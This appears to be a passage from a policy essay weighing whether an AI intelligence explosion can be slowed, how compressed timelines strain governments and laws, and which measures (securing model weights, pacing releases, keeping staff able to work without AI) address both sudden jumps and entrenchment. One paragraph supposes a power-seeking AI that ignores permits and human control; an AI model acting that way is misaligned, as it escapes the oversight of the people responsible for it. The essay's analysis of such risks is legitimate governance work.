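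Models could improve rapidly while most of life changes slowly. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that AI has to pass through courts, regulators, old computer systems and cultural habits before it transforms an economy. Working around these obstacles also takes time. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies avoided the expensive Western research process by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, but still needed years of trials and negotiations with regulators.

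Slow adoption could also slow model development, because training costs so much that developers eventually need customer revenue to pay for it. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, considers it slightly more likely that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unaffected. Most of the money invested in data centres would then be lost, and the building boom would end. That would weaken both the research loop and the pressure to adopt AI.

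The essay's argument depends on AI systems doing what people tell them. Its example is a vast network of AI companies working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease, with 99.9 percent of trade taking place between machines. The network still needs permits, trials and human judgements about risk, because a human set the goal. These bottlenecks are a good reason to expect slow economic change. But a system that wanted power for itself wouldn't apply for a permit, so they offer much less protection against a jump that produces hostile AI.

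### What an explosion would do to government

Smith concludes that slowing AI down can't prevent an explosion. Halving the pace might delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one.

Even before his essay appeared, people who worry about an explosion had a reply, which is that the speed of events affects which decisions people can make. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only a day to decide.

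Laws would fall behind in the same way. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Davidson that an explosion would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one. At that speed, a law that takes two years to pass would be six years of normal progress out of date when it takes effect, rather than two. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before an explosion begins.

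Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies would no longer feel able to slow down even if their own systems were going wrong. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as saying that holding back a dangerous system for safety reasons could end with someone leaking or stealing it.

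Smith is right that a delay achieves little by itself. Five extra years in which nobody improves security or drafts a treaty would only postpone the problem. But he overlooks what people could build in that time, including the ability to stop later, which may matter far more than the delay.

### Which measures serve both accounts?

Someone who expects a jump will want to finish preparing before it could plausibly happen, and to limit the pace of development. *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and many co-authors that Lawfare discusses, would delay superintelligence by having the United States and China open their AI research to each other. Someone who expects entrenchment will care more about keeping trained staff, working alternatives and the ability to reverse course. Some measures help with both problems, but others reduce one and worsen the other.

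| Measure | Effect on the danger from a jump | Effect on entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Leaves the leader free to slow down | Very little |
| Limit the pace of new models | Gives people time to prepare | Helps only if they use the time, because existing AI keeps spreading |
| Use AI widely in government | Helps officials keep up | Makes officials less able to work without it |
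| Spread data centres across several countries | Makes one winner less likely, but a halt needs more governments to agree | Reduces dependence on a single country |
| Run research and public services on separate computers | Lets a government stop research without stopping ambulances | Very little |
| Keep trained people and rehearse working without AI | Makes an emergency shutdown affordable | Keeps the reversal cost low |

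The sharpest conflict concerns AI in government. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to remove bureaucratic obstacles to it, and *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends AI for courts and regulators. Christiano argues in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that refusing to use AI also has risks if rivals don't refuse. He expects large parts of AI development to become so hard for humans to follow that people will have to rely on AI to review other AI. But each office that comes to depend on AI in this way makes it harder to stop using AI later.

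A government could limit the damage by paying for some human work that it doesn't need. Suppose a tax office can settle a case for £10 with AI or £30 without it. If staff settle one case in five unaided, the average cost is £14, which is 40 percent more than full automation but less than half the cost of doing everything by hand. For the extra £4 per case, the office keeps people who know how to do the job, as a form of insurance.

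Rehearsals and trained staff come closest to being equally useful under both accounts. They make reversal easier, and they make a minister more willing to order a shutdown on limited evidence. However, staff may not be trained in time. *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that a good plan must work whether the crucial events come by 2027 or later. A hospital can rehearse a day without AI within weeks, but training a radiologist takes years. Protecting model weights and giving research its own off switch are therefore more urgent. Governments should start training radiologists at the same time, because if they wait to see whether a jump happens, they will lose years they need for training.
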